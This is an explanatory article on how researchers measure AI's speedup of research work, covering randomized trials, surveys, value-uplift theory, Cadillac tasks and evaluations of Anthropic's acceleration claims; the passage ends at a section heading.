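# Measuring how much AI speeds up research: study designs, metrics and their limits

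## Why AI's contribution to research is hard to measure

Researchers, including those at AI companies, now have AI systems write code, run experiments and analyse results, but estimates of how much AI adds to their work conflict. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that experienced software developers in an early 2025 trial took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in early 2026 typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase as in 2024. Yet in April 2026 the company had estimated that its overall progress had accelerated by "well short of" a doubling (quoted in Kwa, 2026).

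All four figures are estimates of *uplift*, the factor by which AI increases what a person or group gets done, compared with the same people working without AI. They conflict partly because they measure different quantities: hours spent on a task, the value of a month's work, lines of code and a company's pace of progress. AI could raise one of these eightfold while barely changing another. But a good deal of disagreement would remain even if everyone measured the same quantity, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without AI.

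### One researcher, one task

Suppose a researcher needs a script that re-runs an old experiment on new data. She gives most of the job to a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code on its own), checks the result and finishes in two hours. Her *speedup factor* is the time she would have needed without AI, divided by those two hours. The factor is 3x if the job would have taken her six hours by hand, and 0.75x, a slowdown, if it would have taken ninety minutes. She did the job only once, with AI, so she has no measurement of how long it would have taken by hand. That missing number belongs to the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same work without AI.

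When a researcher has used an AI agent to do a job, it is hard to know how long she would have taken without it. She could repeat the job without the agent the next day, but she would already know where the old data is and which columns have errors, so the second attempt would take too little time. A colleague could do the job by hand, but then any difference between the two people would be mixed up with the effect of AI. She could also guess, but people guess badly. METR notes that participants in the early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

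AI's contribution is even harder to measure when the task would not have been done without AI. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not have happened otherwise, which is surely right, since few companies would give an engineer four years to do it. Claude therefore did not save Anthropic four years, because without it the errors would have stayed and the engineer would have worked on something else. The gain is the value of having fewer errors minus the value of that other work, and neither is on record.

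"Without AI" is also somewhat ambiguous, because people who rely on AI may fall out of practice. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had gone about five months without writing any code. If that person lost access to AI tomorrow, they would probably be rusty and program more slowly than they did in 2024. Measured against the rusty programmer, the uplift is larger than it would be against the same programmer had they stayed in practice. Both comparisons are defensible. The first measures what a company would lose if its tools went down for a month, while the second is closer to measuring how much faster research goes than it would have gone had the tools never existed.

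AI's effect is even harder to measure for a whole company. There is no second Anthropic with the same staff and chips but without Claude. The closest comparison is Anthropic's own past, but much besides AI has changed since then. In a November 2026 post, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He can presumably see far more of the company's internal data than outsiders can, so secrecy is not the only obstacle.

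### Some terms from statistics

Nobody can know how long that one script would have taken the researcher without AI, but it is possible to estimate the average over many scripts. The standard method is a *randomized trial*, in which chance decides which tasks, or which people, can use AI. For example, a developer might list forty bugs and toss a coin for each to decide whether she may use AI on it. Easy and hard bugs will then be split roughly evenly between the two groups, so the average time for the bugs without AI, the *control group*, can be used to estimate how long the others would have taken by hand. In a biology laboratory, the control group might be technicians who have to plan an experiment with textbooks and a search engine while their colleagues also have a chatbot.

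Assigning tasks at random does not produce perfectly matched groups, so researchers report a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, commonly 95%. The 2025 trial found a 19% slowdown, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The whole interval is on the slow side, though its lower end is close to no effect. When some of the same developers took part in a later round, METR estimated that AI cut their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. That range includes a large speedup, no effect and a small slowdown. These intervals account only for chance variation, not for errors from studying the wrong people or tasks or using the wrong measure, which are mostly the larger worries in this field.

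A *selection effect* is a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's later round, a growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Those are probably the people whom AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate of the speedup is too low. Selection can also make an estimate too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed about its survey replied, and if AI enthusiasts are more likely than others to respond, the results will overstate how much the tools help. The same bias can arise from the choice of tasks, as when a laboratory tests an AI planner only on its best-documented procedures.

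*External validity* is how far a result holds for other people, tasks, tools and dates. Programmers who have maintained one project for years know it so well that an AI assistant may not help them much, while a chemist writing her first analysis script could benefit a lot from it. Dates matter at least as much, because the tools change within months. A careful result about the AI of early 2025 still holds for that period, but it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

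A *proxy measure* is something easy to count that stands in for something hard to count. Lines of code are a proxy for progress on a piece of software, and the number of samples a laboratory processes is a proxy for what it learns from them. Anthropic warns that its own figure, the eightfold rise, is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Hours are also a proxy, though this is easier to forget, and they don't capture differences in the quality of the work. Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

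### What fills the gap

Every method of estimating uplift needs a substitute for the missing counterfactual, and the methods differ mainly in the substitute they use.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers observe | What stands in for the same work without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | Time taken, or quality of the result | Similar tasks or people that chance placed in the control group |
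| Time records and logs | Screen recordings, activity logs, transcripts of work with AI | An estimate of how long the work in the record would have taken by hand |
| Output counts | Code, commits (saved changes to code), papers | The output of the same people or firm before AI, or of others who use it less |
| Surveys | Workers' answers | The respondent's own idea of a month without AI |
| Company indices | A score that the company tracks across its models or its work | The company's earlier trend, extended forward |

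Only trials compare work done with AI to work observed under the same conditions without it, which is why researchers give them so much weight. But METR points out that trials are very expensive and may become more so, since tasks without AI take longer and longer relative to tasks with it. Logs and counts from ordinary work are large, fairly cheap and cover a far wider range of tasks, but the heaviest AI users chose to use it that much, and they may differ from other people in ways the logs don't show. Surveys are cheap and easy to run inside an AI company, and they can address questions that no other method can, but respondents have trouble with complicated questions about quantities, such as those about a hypothetical month.

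Comparisons with the past deserve somewhat more credit than they sometimes get when the earlier trend was stable. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude began to run code itself. That timing is decent evidence that the new capability caused the increase, but it is no evidence that lines of code measure research.

Company indices rest on the same kind of comparison at a larger scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR compared how fast the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models (their results on standard sets of test problems) had grown before and after October 2025, and found that growth had nearly doubled. The older trend serves as the control group, but it shows only what would have happened had nothing changed. A company can also speed up because it hires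 more people, collects better data or has a good idea. An index therefore needs a further argument about how much of the change AI caused, and the interval around the trend doesn't include the uncertainty in that argument.

### Who uses the estimates

These technical disagreements matter in practice because a formal commitment at Anthropic depends on the answer. The company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the July 2026 version. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. By the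 time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

The condition about attribution is a counterfactual claim written into a company's rules, and the company cannot settle it with a staff survey or a count of code. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, guesses that each researcher's output would have to rise about 3.5 times to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on computing power. The word "expect" also lets the company meet the threshold by forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before stated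 that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner is right that both can be true. But allowing a forecast makes the quality of the company's measurements more important, since the forecast starts from them.

Outside evaluators use estimates of how much AI speeds up research to check AI companies' claims about risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the early-warning threshold. After eleven weeks with the company's internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Evaluators also assess the methods behind the estimates. METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report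 gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Readers then have to decide how far to trust the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defends the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but he accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. Both points seem fair, and together they mean that outsiders mostly cannot reproduce the best-informed public estimate.

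Forecasters want to know how much AI speeds up research because the acceleration may compound, with faster research producing better AI sooner, which then speeds up research further. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build their own successors. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR report moved many people towards earlier dates, though he changed his own view only slightly. Small differences in the starting figure make a large difference to such forecasts. 80,000 Hours gives METR's range for the current pace as 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Before any compounding, a calendar year at that pace brings between about sixteen months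 and three years of progress at the old rate.

A forecaster can tolerate some errors that a company deciding whether it has crossed a threshold cannot. If a survey always overstates uplift by half, the level is wrong but the trend is still usable. This is true only if the error stays constant, which it may not when the tools, tasks and respondents all change between surveys.

Governments are the worst placed to measure AI's contribution to research, because they cannot run randomised experiments inside private laboratories. According to ETV Bharat, AI companies have supplied most of the detail about the technology and its risks, at a time when the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research,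 and describes access to it as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It recommends gathering the existing indicators more systematically, developing new ones, and designing transparency measures that would let people outside the companies see them regularly.

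## The different quantities called uplift

Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave a median estimate that AI made them 3 times faster, but they estimated that it multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. These answers are compatible because people can get much faster at work that matters little. "Uplift" can also refer to hours saved, increases in output, or the number of extra people that a worker with AI could replace.

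### Time, speed and output

*Time saved* is the number of hours a task would have taken without AI minus the number it took with AI. The *speedup factor* is the first number divided by the second. If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction *p*, which is positive when the task takes longer, the speedup factor is 1/(1 + *p*).

If a task takes ten hours without AI, the 19% slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial would stretch it to 11.9 hours, a speedup factor of 10/11.9, or 0.84x. The 18% reduction in time that METR (2026) estimated in the later round would cut it to 8.2 hours, or 1.22x. An 80% reduction would leave two hours, or 5x, and a 90% reduction would double that factor to 10x. The phrase "80% faster" is best avoided because it could mean either 1.8x or 5x.

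Averaging speedup factors across tasks can also mislead. Suppose two tasks each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts one to an hour but doesn't help with the other. The average of 10x and 1x is 5.5x, but the two tasks together take eleven hours instead of twenty, which is a speedup of about 1.8x.

An *output multiplier* is the factor by which the amount produced in a given period increases, such as the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic. It depends on how people spend their hours as well as on how fast they work. An engineer who codes three times as fast and doubles her coding hours writes six times as much code, but she no longer does whatever she used to do in those extra hours. Kwa infers the uplift in a researcher's whole output from Anthropic's eightfold rise, which requires further assumptions about how much code contributes to research.

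### Old tasks and new tasks

To calculate a speedup factor for a whole week, one needs a list of the week's tasks, and AI changes what people put on the list. In a note of May 2026, METR therefore distinguishes three measures. *Uplift on old tasks* is the speedup factor over the tasks people did before AI was available. *Uplift on new tasks* is the speedup factor over the tasks they choose once they have AI, including any they still do by hand. *Value uplift* is the factor by which the value of their work rises, allowing for the change of tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, the three always come in the same order:

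uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR illustrates this with a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day between writing documents and writing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase), each of which takes her an hour. The value of her day is the square root of the product of the two counts, so a day with only one kind of work is worth nothing, and the best split is four hours on each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. With this value function an even split of hours is still best, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

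In a second version of the example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The table shows the calculations for both versions.

| | Pull request falls from 1 hour to ½ hour | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Day before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
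| Uplift on old tasks | 8 hours / 6 hours = +33% | 8 hours / 4.8 hours = +67% |
| Value uplift | √(4 × 8) / √(4 × 4) = +41% | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 hours / 8 hours = +50% | 24 hours / 8 hours = +200% |

In the first version, the choice of measure hardly matters. In the second, one person could truthfully say that AI made the engineer 1.7 times as productive, another could truthfully say three times, and a third who counted only pull requests would report five times.

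The tasks in real studies don't always match either list. METR suspects that developers in its two trials chose tasks based on times somewhere between how long the work took before AI and how long it takes with AI. If so, 0.84x and 1.22x don't exactly measure uplift on either old or new tasks.

### Why value lies in between

The inequality comes from the economics of the cost of living, where Konüs proved it in 1924. When prices change, statisticians can compare the cost of what people used to buy at the old and new prices (a Laspeyres index), or the cost of what they buy now (a Paasche index). If some goods have become cheaper, using the old purchases understates how much better off people are, because it leaves out their switch to the cheaper goods, while using the new purchases overstates it, because people would not have bought those goods in those amounts at the old prices. Konüs's "true"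 index lies between the two and compares the least that people must spend, at each set of prices, to live equally well. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, apply the result to work by treating tasks as goods, the hours each task takes as its price, and the working day as the budget.

With AI, the engineer can finish her old day's work in six hours. If she spends the other two on the same mix of tasks, she produces 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, a third more of each and so a third more value. She would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so value uplift can't be lower than uplift on old tasks.

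For the other half, her new day's work would take twelve hours by hand. Before AI, she could have done two thirds of it in her eight hours, which would have been worth 3.77 by her value function. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, which were worth 4. Her old day was therefore worth at least two thirds as much as her new one, so the value of her work can't have risen by more than half.

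Both steps assume that doing a third more of everything produces a third more value. This is often doubtful in research, since the tenth repetition of an experiment usually adds less than the second. Cunningham and Whitfill also define value uplift in hours, as the time needed by hand to reach some level of value divided by the time needed with AI. The engineer would need 11.3 hours by hand to match the value of her new eight-hour day, which gives the same 41%. Without the scaling assumption, value uplift is no longer a single number, because it depends on whether the value to be matched is that of the old day or the new one.

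### How readily people switch tasks

How far apart the measures lie depends on how readily one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, a draft by one of the two economists behind the formal note, gives a formula for it. If AI speeds up a share *s* of someone's working time by a factor β, their output rises by the factor

[(1 − *s*) + *s* β^(ε − 1)]^(1/(ε − 1))

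where *s* is the share before AI and ε is the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how strongly people shift towards work that has become cheaper. At zero they need the different kinds of work in fixed proportions. At one they keep the same split of hours, as METR's engineer does, and the formula reduces to β^*s*. At very high values any kind of work will do as well as any other. Cunningham's figures for a 5x speedup on a tenth of someone's time are these:

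| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if the tenth is the share before AI | Rise in output if the tenth is the share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| ½ | 12% | 26% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited | 400% | Impossible, since people would do nothing else |

Uplift on old tasks is 8.7% throughout the middle column because the old work now takes 92% of the time it used to. Uplift on new tasks is 40% wherever the last column has an entry. So a study that finds a 5x speedup on a tenth of people's work leaves most of the question about uplift unanswered, especially if it doesn't say whether it measured that share before or after AI. Researchers could work out the elasticity by measuring the share at both times, provided that the elasticity is constant.

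How strongly people respond to price changes may well not be constant. Cunningham imagines an invention that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who never bought gold gains nothing when the gain is measured with her old basket of purchases. If she then spends 1% of her income on things made of gold, her new basket would have cost almost twice her income at the old prices, so measured with that basket, the invention has nearly doubled her wealth. Her real gain is probably small, because steel had served her well. Nobody could have predicted her purchases from how people respond to small changes in the price of gold, because the switch happens only once gold is very cheap.

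For large changes, Cunningham therefore recommends tracing the whole *demand curve*, which shows how much of a task people would do at each level of time required. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Suppose a researcher builds one data dashboard a month when each takes ten hours. She would build a second if they took six hours each, a third at four hours, a fourth at three and a fifth at two. AI cuts the time to one hour, so she builds five. The first saves her nine hours. The second was worth six hours to her and took one, for a gain of five, and the remaining three bring gains of three, two and one. If an hour is always worth the same to her, her total gain is twenty hours. Multiplying the nine hours saved per dashboard by the one she used to build gives nine hours, and multiplying by the five she builds now gives forty-five.

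### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term *Cadillac task* for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it easy. The term comes from Cunningham's comparison of AI to a fall in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. A Toyota owner who switches gets a nicer car, but she gains less than the original price difference because she was never willing to pay it.

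Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also made such apps easier to build, but not enough for him to bother. Work that would once have taken him months now takes minutes, so his uplift on these new tasks is enormous. Yet he had built practically no apps before, which suggests that they were worth much less to him than months of effort. In such cases, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

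This argument sets an upper limit on a task's value, but the limit can be high. The 800 fixes Claude shipped at Anthropic were presumably worth less than the four years they would have taken by hand, but they could still have been worth six months of an engineer's time. A task that nobody did before AI therefore isn't necessarily a Cadillac task, because that depends on the task's value.

Even one such task can distort a week's figures. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a forty-hour week on a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Even if AI did nothing for the other thirty-six hours, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9x. METR expected many cases like this among its respondents and was surprised that the gap between their speed and value answers wasn't larger. Cadillac tasks may be less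 common than METR thought, but METR also suspects that people tend to think about speed when asked about productivity, which would narrow the gap even if Cadillac tasks were common.

The same problem affects any study that estimates how long finished work would have taken by hand. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate this for code that engineers contributed to OpenAI's Codex. It treats the estimates as only an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. METR (2026) applied a similar method to its own staff's Claude Code sessions and got time-savings factors from about 1.5x to 13x, but these apply only to tasks for which staff had chosen to use the tool.

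Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they don't test it, and the same pattern would appear if workers overestimated their productivity gains.

### When the ordering fails

The inequality assumes that people choose their tasks to get the most value out of their time, and that they know how much AI helps with each. A developer who overestimates AI's help, as participants in METR's early-2025 trial did on average, could easily move towards tasks where AI slows her down.

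People also practise using AI on tasks where it doesn't help yet. Suppose METR's engineer, in the first version of the example, spends seven hours of her day practising writing documents with AI, which saves her no time, and one hour on two pull requests. Her new list would take nine hours by hand, so her uplift is 12.5% on new tasks, compared with 33% on old tasks. The value of her day has fallen by 6%. The practice may be worthwhile, but anyone who measures her uplift that week will get the three quantities in the wrong order.

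Estimates of uplift also depend on how work is divided into tasks, and there is no standard way to divide it. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory, at Anthropic, estimated that Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%, on the basis that people use it for around 11% of work tasks and that it cuts the time for those by 80%. METR thinks this estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, although it looks like a lower bound because it uses old tasks from O\*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation involves. The 80% comes from particular requests, such as translating one paragraph into French, while the catalogue's entry covers all of a translator's written work. If people bring Claude the parts of a job that it does best, and do more of those parts because they now take less time, a 5x speedup on the requests is consistent with almost no gain in value.

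### Copies of a worker

*Labor equivalents* express uplift as a number of people. METR asked respondents to imagine that their team had to replace them with people of the same skills and knowledge but no AI: "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The answer can differ from value uplift because two people rarely get twice as much done as one. They have to brief each other, and some steps can't start until others have finished. If a second copy adds only 60% as much as the first, it takes two copies without AI to match a researcher whose output AI has multiplied by 1.6.

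Kwa draws the same distinction for research. *Serial* uplift of 2x means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything, while *parallel* uplift of 2x means that it is as useful as having twice as many researchers. If the extra researchers would have got in each other's way, a report that AI "doubles the research workforce" is a weaker claim than that it doubles the speed of research. METR expected respondents to give higher numbers for copies than for the time they would have needed to do equally valuable work alone, but the answers didn't clearly show this, perhaps because respondents weren't thinking about coordination.

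### Which quantity answers which question

| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time saved | How many hours does AI free up on a given task? |
| Speedup factor | How much sooner will a given task be finished? |
| Output multiplier | How much more code, or how many more papers, does a team produce? |
| Uplift on old tasks | How much faster would a typical week's work from 2021 go with today's tools? |
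| Uplift on new tasks | How much longer would this week's work take if the tools went down and nobody dropped anything? |
| Value uplift | How much more is people's work worth because they have AI? |
| Labor equivalents | How many people without AI would a manager need in order to replace one person who has it? |

A company's pace of progress is another quantity, and it can't be inferred from its workers' productivity. Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive, while the pace of benchmark progress roughly doubled, according to The Indian Express's account of METR's November 2026 report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the staff figure very little weight, partly because individual gains are not the same as acceleration of the whole company. Forecasters who want to know whether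 the acceleration will feed on itself need a different quantity, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the research effort gained from each further unit of AI capability. They point out that a survey of how much today's AI helps doesn't measure this.

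## Trials on tasks set by the experimenter

A researcher can measure the speedup factor for one well-defined job by giving everyone that job and randomly choosing who may use AI. She then compares how long the two groups took and how many people in each got it right. The result applies to that job, not to uplift on old tasks or uplift on new tasks, because the participants didn't choose what to work on. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term partly because the word doesn't specify the study design or the quantity that the study estimates.

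### Four trials

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of this kind, which is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines of code and whole functions as they typed. The other 50 could use any resource except Copilot, including web searches. Each participant was timed until their program first passed all twelve tests, which they could read but not change. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

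About a quarter of the programmers didn't finish, and the averages exclude them. The pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so programmers who had fallen far behind had little reason to continue. If more slow programmers gave up in the control group than in the Copilot group, the trial understated Copilot's effect. But the groups' completion rates differed by only 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

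Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from that task and designed one closer to ordinary work at Google. In the summer of 2024, 96 Google engineers received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar C++ code. They had to add a service that logs messages from an invented product, update the build and test files to match, and get every test to pass. Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a paste function that adapts code to its new location, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. The engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with an interval from about 40% less time to 3% more.

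The interval is wide because individual engineers' times varied greatly, from 4 to 271 minutes. Doing a task once affects how a person does it the second time, so in a trial with a single task the *unit of randomization* (what is randomly assigned to the AI or no-AI condition) has to be the person. Differences between people can then easily hide an effect of 20%.

Paradis and colleagues think they found a smaller effect than Peng and colleagues mainly because they studied Google engineers instead of freelancers with more varied skills. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference between the Copilot result and the slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial to task complexity. Either explanation could be right, but the trials differ in participants, tasks, tools and dates, so the results can't show which difference matters. The Copilot and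 Google intervals also overlap, so part of the gap between those two results may be due to chance.

A more recent trial, run by Anthropic to test whether AI helps or hinders people learning a new skill, found no clear speedup. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete and correct solutions to both tasks. The two groups' average times did not differ significantly (p = 0.391, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time). The AI group scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library.

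Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings suggest why the assistant saved so little time. Some participants spent up to eleven minutes composing questions to it. The four who had it write all the code averaged 19.5 minutes, while four who repeatedly asked it to find or check for errors averaged 31. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't randomized, but it suggests that the same tool can produce quite different speedups depending on how people use it.

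A pilot of the same trial, with 20 people, had found a significant speedup. Several people in the control group got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60% of that group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, which found no significant speedup. A few lines of instructions may be enough to change the conclusion of such a trial, although results from 20 people are noisy and the hints may not be the whole explanation.

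*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents speed up reproducing a published result from its code and data, a task that researchers really do. Five participants, all coauthors of the study, worked on 20 machine learning and social science papers, with or without agents. Agents made them about twice as fast. A fifth of the attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit, while every attempt with AI finished in time. An attempt that would have taken six hours without AI was therefore recorded as taking three, so the true speedup is probably larger. But five coauthors are a small and unusual sample.

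| Trial | Task | AI tool | Speedup factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Simple web server | Copilot, 2022 | 2.3x | 1.3x to 9x |
| Paradis and colleagues | Logging service in existing code | Google's internal tools, 2024 | 1.3x | 0.97x to 1.7x |
| Shen and Tamkin | Two exercises with a new library | Chat assistant using GPT-4o | No significant difference | p = 0.391 |
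| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing published results | AI agents | About 2x, probably understated | Statistically significant |

### Advantages of a shared task

When everyone does the same task, AI can't change the scope of the work. In Peng's trial, for example, both groups had to pass the same twelve tests. Participants also can't avoid tasks where AI would help them most, or add "Cadillac tasks", which they would do only because AI makes them quick.

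Trials on set tasks are also fairly cheap. Shen and Tamkin paid each participant $150, so the fees for their main trial came to about $8,000. When a new model comes out, researchers can give the same task to new people. They could save more by reusing the old control group's times, but then participants would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups. The task may also have entered the new model's training data.

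People will usually agree to work without AI for an hour, but some use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the control group used AI, and stricter warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour with AI. If a quarter of the control group secretly use AI, the group's average falls to 52.5 minutes, and a true speedup of 2x looks like 1.75x. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

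Other researchers avoid the problem by giving the control group a weaker AI tool. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. The students with the agent were quicker and met more of the requirements. But this design measures the benefit of an agent over a limited chatbot, which is probably smaller than its benefit over no AI.

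### How far the results carry over

Many set tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. Peng's server only had to turn one piece of text into another, without handling network traffic. Participants didn't have to fit it into an existing system or ask a colleague what it was for. The Google task was more realistic, but Paradis and colleagues had to keep it under three hours, and they point out that real problems often have no obvious or definitive solution.

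Tidy tasks probably exaggerate the speedup. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a study in which Copilot reduced effort by about 70% on simple tasks but only about 20% on more complex ones. If effort is proportional to time, those are speedups of 3.3x and 1.25x. AI can still help in an existing codebase. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues asked developers to add a feature to a Java web application in late 2024, and the median time was 30.7% lower among those who used AI. However, the researchers put people who already liked using AI in the AI group, so differences between the developers may explain some of the gap.

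Participants in these trials also rarely know the code, so the results are a poor guide to how much AI helps people who have worked on a project for years. The Trio trial shows, though, that unfamiliarity doesn't guarantee a speedup.

AI models may also have been trained on many similar tasks. Web servers in JavaScript are a standard exercise, with many examples online. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a trial in a company whose developers program industrial robots in a specialised language called RAPID. On each of six set tasks, developers with an AI agent took at least as long as those without one. The sample was very small, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if models had been trained on little RAPID code.

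Short set tasks can also hide some of AI's benefits. A participant with only one task has nothing else to do while an agent works on it, but at her job she could start a second agent or answer a colleague's question. The task may also become too easy for agents. If an agent can write Peng's server from a single instruction, a new trial of that task would mainly measure how quickly people read the instructions and check the result.

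### Code that passes tests but isn't acceptable

A trial that stops timing when the code passes its tests leaves out any further work a reviewer would ask for. METR (2026) investigated how often AI-written code passes tests but falls short of a project's standards. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models fix real issues from open-source projects and automatic tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes from three of the projects. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written each one.

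The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% would become 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores on average. Some of the rejected fixes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other parts of the code or failed to solve the original problem.

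METR doesn't conclude that AI agents can't write acceptable code. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. The programmers in Peng's trial could also correct Copilot's suggestions as they worked, so the rejection rate for their code may have been quite different.

The finding matters more when the measured saving is small. In Google's trial, the AI group finished 18 minutes sooner on average. If their code had needed 18 more minutes of revision than the control group's, AI would have saved no time. In Peng's trial, about 90 extra minutes of revision would have cancelled the saving. Neither trial measured revision time, and code written by hand can need revision too.

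Using AI may also cause problems later, when somebody has to change the code. Balepur and colleagues asked their students to extend their web pages using only the limited chatbot. The students who had built theirs with an agent started from better code but did only slightly better, and they scored much lower on questions about how their code worked. Borg and colleagues gave code from their first phase to new developers, who extended it without AI. Each developer was randomly assigned code written with or without AI, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took or in the quality of the result. These findings are compatible, because people who use an agent may understand their own code less well even if the code is no harder for a stranger to understand.

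### Better set tasks

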